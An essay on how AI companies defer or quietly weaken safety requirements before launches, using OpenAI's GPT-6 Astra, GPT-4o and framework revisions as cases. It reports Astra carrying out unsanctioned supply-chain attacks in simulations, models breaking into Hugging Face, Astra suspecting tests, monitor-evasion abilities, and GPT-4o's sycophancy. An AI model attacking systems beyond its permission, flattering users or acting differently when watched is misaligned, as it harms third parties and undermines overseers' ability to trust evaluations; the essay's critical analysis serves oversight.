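The evidence that Astra behaves better is meant to offset the concern that its reasoning is less revealing, but that evidence partly depends on the reasoning. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought in its simulation of employees' coding tasks, so some of Astra's improvement over Sol could come from less revealing reasoning. Astra also improved in tests that measured the model's actions directly. In simulated workplaces, with OpenAI's usual rules about asking for approval, it caused unintended outcomes in 3 per cent of cases, compared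 with 8 per cent for Sol.

Outside evaluators were more cautious. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which found that Astra carried out these unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other programs rely on. OpenAI's system card summarises the tests, in which Astra worked on difficult security exercises and the internet appeared to be available by accident. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in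 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Nobody was harmed, because other models simulated all the systems and people involved. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

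AISI also measured abilities that could help a model evade monitoring. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol, and could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. AISI had limited time and didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, so it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

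Commentators disagreed more about how reassuring the facts were than about the facts themselves. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Gonzales (2026) argued that good behaviour and visibility are separate properties, and that businesses may need safeguards outside the model, such as access controls, logs and human approval. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* highlighted the out-of-bounds attacks, but also noted that the security lab Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

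OpenAI's public statements fill in some of a deferral record:

| Entry | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A commitment to keep its models monitorable, with no minimum level |
| Evidence of the gap | Detailed results from its own tests and a summary of AISI's |
| Compensating control | Better behaviour in tests, and monitoring of actions as well as reasoning |
| Owner | No named person |
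| Expiry date | None, though it planned to share more "in the coming months" |
| Finding that triggers withdrawal | No further decline "beyond a limit" without new evidence of good behaviour, and no figure for the limit |

OpenAI's internal safeguards report contains more than the company made public, so some of the missing entries may exist. It may also be reasonable to wait before setting a figure, since these measurements are new and a badly chosen limit could give false confidence. But until OpenAI states the limit, outsiders can't tell whether a later model has crossed it, and staff who think a model has crossed it will have to argue about what the limit was.

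AISI's results suggest that OpenAI or its customers could now require explicit written limits and no route to the real internet whenever Astra works on difficult security tasks. The written limits alone cut out-of-bounds runs from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

A new product should also reopen the decision. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that runs all day can do far more between human checks than one that answers a single request. Under DSDM's rule, the company would have to reprioritise monitorability for that product, and a requirement that was a Should Have for a chatbot could well be a Must Have for an always-on agent.

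## Recognising when a deadline has turned a must into a should

A deferral leaves a record that other people can check. A company can also release a model with an unmet must and leave no record, if the team keeps the requirement listed as a must but accepts less as meeting it. The requirement has then become a should, although nobody decided to lower it. This is easier than openly dropping a must, which requires a decision by someone above the team.

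### Five ways to weaken a must

Suppose again that the payment assistant obeys 2 per cent of hidden instructions in testing, four times the agreed limit, and the planned release is a few days away. The team could still report every must as met after doing any of these:

| What happens | The sign in the project's records |
|---|---|
| The team changes the criterion once it knows the result | The current wording is dated later than the test |
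| The team shortens the testing | The plan calls for 600 attempts and the report covers 200, or the team tested an earlier version of the model |
| The team splits the must and demotes the hard half | The half that became a should is the half that was failing |
| The team accepts a workaround that nobody has tested | The record names a compensating control but gives no results for it |
| The company announces the launch before the tests end | The announcement is dated earlier than the final test report |

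Shortened testing is hard to notice because the wording of the criterion stays the same. If the assistant really obeys 1 per cent of hidden instructions, twice the limit, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through 600 attempts without a failure, but a 13 per cent chance of getting through 200. A team that cuts the test to a third of its length and still counts "no failures" as a pass has made the must much easier to meet.

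Splitting a requirement is often good practice, and the DSDM Consortium recommends it. It becomes a problem when the team splits the requirement because of the test results. Suppose the assistant obeys 0.3 per cent of the instructions hidden in emails and 6 per cent of those hidden on web pages, and so fails a single must that covers both. If the team then makes the email limit a must and the web limit a should, the same assistant meets every must.

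An early announcement makes failure harder to admit, though it doesn't weaken a must by itself. After the announcement, a failed test means public embarrassment and perhaps a broken contract as well as a few weeks' delay, so the other four become more tempting. An early announcement is also the only one of the five signs that outsiders can usually see.

### Squeezed testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

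GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Testers then fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could keep the date its leaders had set. One of the three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

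OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners", and that it had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work. A member of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had begun practice runs a few weeks earlier and had evaluators in several cities ready to start. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

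The fallback was good planning that a DSDM team could copy, because it would have let the company keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. But it depended on someone recognising a failure in time, and the company's team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass. The report gives no evidence that the model should have failed, but it does document a process that left very little room to conclude that it had.

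OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and found that the tests had also become less thorough.

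When a journalist asked about the cuts, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the revised Preparedness Framework, which the company had published a few days after the report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a greater reliance on automated evaluations, which can keep up with more frequent releases. This partly answers the concern, because a program can run in an afternoon what once took a team a month, so a shorter test isn't necessarily weaker. But automated tests mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of, and six months with a model also gives testers time to find others. To tell whether a must has slipped, a team should compare the tests it ran on the final model with the tests it planned, and pay less attention to the number of days.

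### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Later in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through review.

The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague unease. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after it had reached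 all users.

The numbers were also not fully independent of the model's training. One change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI then judged the update partly by whether users liked it. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on that test even if it had other faults.

This episode shows how easily a measurement that favours release can outweigh a concern that has no acceptance criterion. It is not a clear case of a deadline weakening a must, because OpenAI's account mentions no deadline and avoiding sycophancy had never been a must. The company's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress.

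OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because the model was more deceptive, is consistent with that change. A team can adopt a milder form of this rule by making it a must that every objection from an expert tester is resolved before release. An objection wouldn't stop the release by itself, since testers can be wrong, but someone would have to investigate it and record what they found.

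### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes Robinson's central complaint, that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take enough care.

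Robinson objected in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. DSDM's incremental delivery rests on much the same idea. Nuclear operators can't put a reactor into service to find out what goes wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

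OpenAI answered that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. It had announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the essay appeared, which gives this claim some support. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches. In the two news reports of the essay, Robinson describes a general lack of care and points to OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during tests, but neither report mentions a particular requirement that the company lowered to meet a date. The resignation is therefore stronger evidence of pressure on OpenAI's staff than of any single must becoming a should.

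In November, OpenAI brought in four outside groups to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. In principle, on-site assessors can notice that a test was shorter than planned, which an outsider reading the finished safety report would probably miss. How much they notice will depend on what OpenAI includes in the agreed scope.

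### Disputes about what a criterion meant

A must can also weaken if the company interprets it more narrowly, even when its text stays the same. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. In February 2026, critics said the company had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said this model had not demonstrated.

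OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly, but critics were disputing that reading when a model's compliance already depended on it. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that the models' autonomy was plain.

Johnson thought that, on a plain reading, the models had also reached the Critical threshold, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it considered the threshold met. The company first applied the Critical rating weeks later, to Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in.

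A team can prevent some of these arguments by writing a few hypothetical results next to each criterion and agreeing which of them would meet it. For the payment assistant, one result might be that it drafts a message to the attacker but doesn't send it, and the team would decide whether that counts as obeying a hidden instruction. That is much easier to decide calmly in January than in the last week before release, when the test results contain 12 such drafts.

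### Musts that depend on a competitor

Some musts are written with an exception. Under OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

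OpenAI still used that framework to rate Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. The clause may not last much longer, since OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint may do little to reduce the total risk. If a company's safeguards turn away 100 criminals and 90 of them get equally good help from a rival's model, the safeguards prevent only ten attacks, while all the company's legitimate users put up with the interruptions and false alarms. Writing the clause in advance is also more honest than making a quiet change in the last week, particularly if the company has promised to announce whenever it uses the clause.

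Critics replied that each exception makes the next one easier. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". It also quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who thought the company was signalling that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone".

Suppose three companies each require a classifier that blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests and have a clause like OpenAI's. A newcomer then releases a similar model that blocks only 60 per cent. The first company lowers its requirement to 85 per cent, which is still more protective than the newcomer's. The second now has two rivals with weaker requirements and settles on 80 per cent, and the third chooses 75. Harmful requests now get through three to five times as often, although all three companies have followed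 their own rules. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would be judging only the risk from its own small change.

The argument for a competitor clause is also limited to some kinds of harm. It works best for misuse, because a criminal can switch from one model to another. It doesn't work for harm to a company's own customers, or for a model that breaks into other systems without being told to, because a second dangerous model adds to the danger from the first. A company that wants such a clause should therefore limit it to misuse, and to abilities that the rival's model actually has.

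In February 2026, Anthropic dealt with the same problem by dropping its commitment to pause training. Under the revised policy, competitors are a factor in the argument for each decision, and an argument that relies heavily on them needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

That approval is a real check, and OpenAI's four conditions don't include one like it. But under the old commitment, Anthropic's staff knew in advance what would happen if the safeguards fell behind, and the new policy leaves more of that to judgement at the time. In DSDM's terms, a pause by Anthropic alone used to be a must and no longer is.

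Companies can also remove a requirement altogether. In the same April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn this was reasonable because the risk is hard to evaluate before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models get closer to posing it. Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice reintroduced part of the requirement.

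### Who has to prove what

On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared the cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working properly. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its managers objected, correctly, that the data on cold and seal damage were inconclusive. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

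One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission that the burden of proof had been reversed. In a normal review, people had to show that it was safe to launch, but that night the engineers had to show that it wasn't. When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has to prove their case loses, so reversing the burden can decide the outcome without changing any requirement.

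An AI team can listen for the same reversal in its own meetings, when "Have we shown that the assistant meets the limit?" becomes "Has anyone shown that a customer would be harmed?" In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI applied the stricter requirements to Astra because it could not rule out that they were needed.

### Telling an honest revision from relabelling

Teams sometimes have good reasons to change a must, even late in a project, as the engineers at Sizewell B did when they relaxed their reliability figure. A rule against changing criteria would force a company to keep bad ones and would probably encourage people to write vague ones.

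Four questions help to tell the two apart: who proposed the change, when, on what evidence, and whether the company would have accepted it with no date at stake. One option after the payment assistant's 2 per cent result was to have customers approve outgoing messages and to rewrite the must so that it limits leaks. Depending on how the company goes about it, that could be an honest revision or a way of passing a failed test:

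| Question | Honest revision | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | The safety lead | The head of product, whose launch is at risk |
| When? | The day after the result, with the release on hold | The day after the result, with the release still on Friday |
| On what evidence? | In a new trial, customers refused 190 of 200 staged leaks | Everyone assumes that customers will read the text |
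| With no date at stake? | Yes, because private messages are as well protected as before | No, because the team would have kept working on the assistant |

In the honest version, the system obeys 2 per cent of hidden instructions, but customers stop 95 per cent of the resulting leaks. Only 0.1 per cent of hidden instructions therefore end in a leak, which is well below the old limit, although customers may become less careful once they are used to the approval screen.

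Both changes come after the result, so the team can't tell them apart by timing alone. But a late change should always lead to a new test, because the assistant can't fail if the team uses the same results to choose the criterion and to show that the assistant meets it.

The evidence for downgrading a requirement matters more than the proposer's position, since a head of product may be right and a safety lead may propose the change because they are tired of arguing. But someone without a stake in the launch has to be able to object, so it matters whether OpenAI still has a separate preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

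The last question is the most revealing and the hardest to answer, because people are poor judges of what they would have decided without the pressure. The company can make the question easier by sending the proposed change to a reviewer who knows the evidence but not the release date. It can also ask whether the team would have tightened the criterion if the results had been surprisingly good. If the team finds flaws in its criteria only when the model fails them, it is probably not judging the criteria on their merits.

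Outsiders can apply the test to company policies too, though with less information. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework while Astra was waiting for release. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI would have had good reason to make the changes it described even with no launch planned. They would add requirements, and Axios reports that most of the existing framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

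Anthropic's revision is harder to judge. It came in the same month that the company said it was getting harder to rule out that a new model had crossed one of its thresholds. The old policy may no longer have suited the models, or it may have been about to become hard to keep. Outsiders can't tell which from the timing. Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone might leave the world less safe, but it could have made the same argument when it made the original promise. To persuade a sceptic, the company would have to show what it had learned since then.
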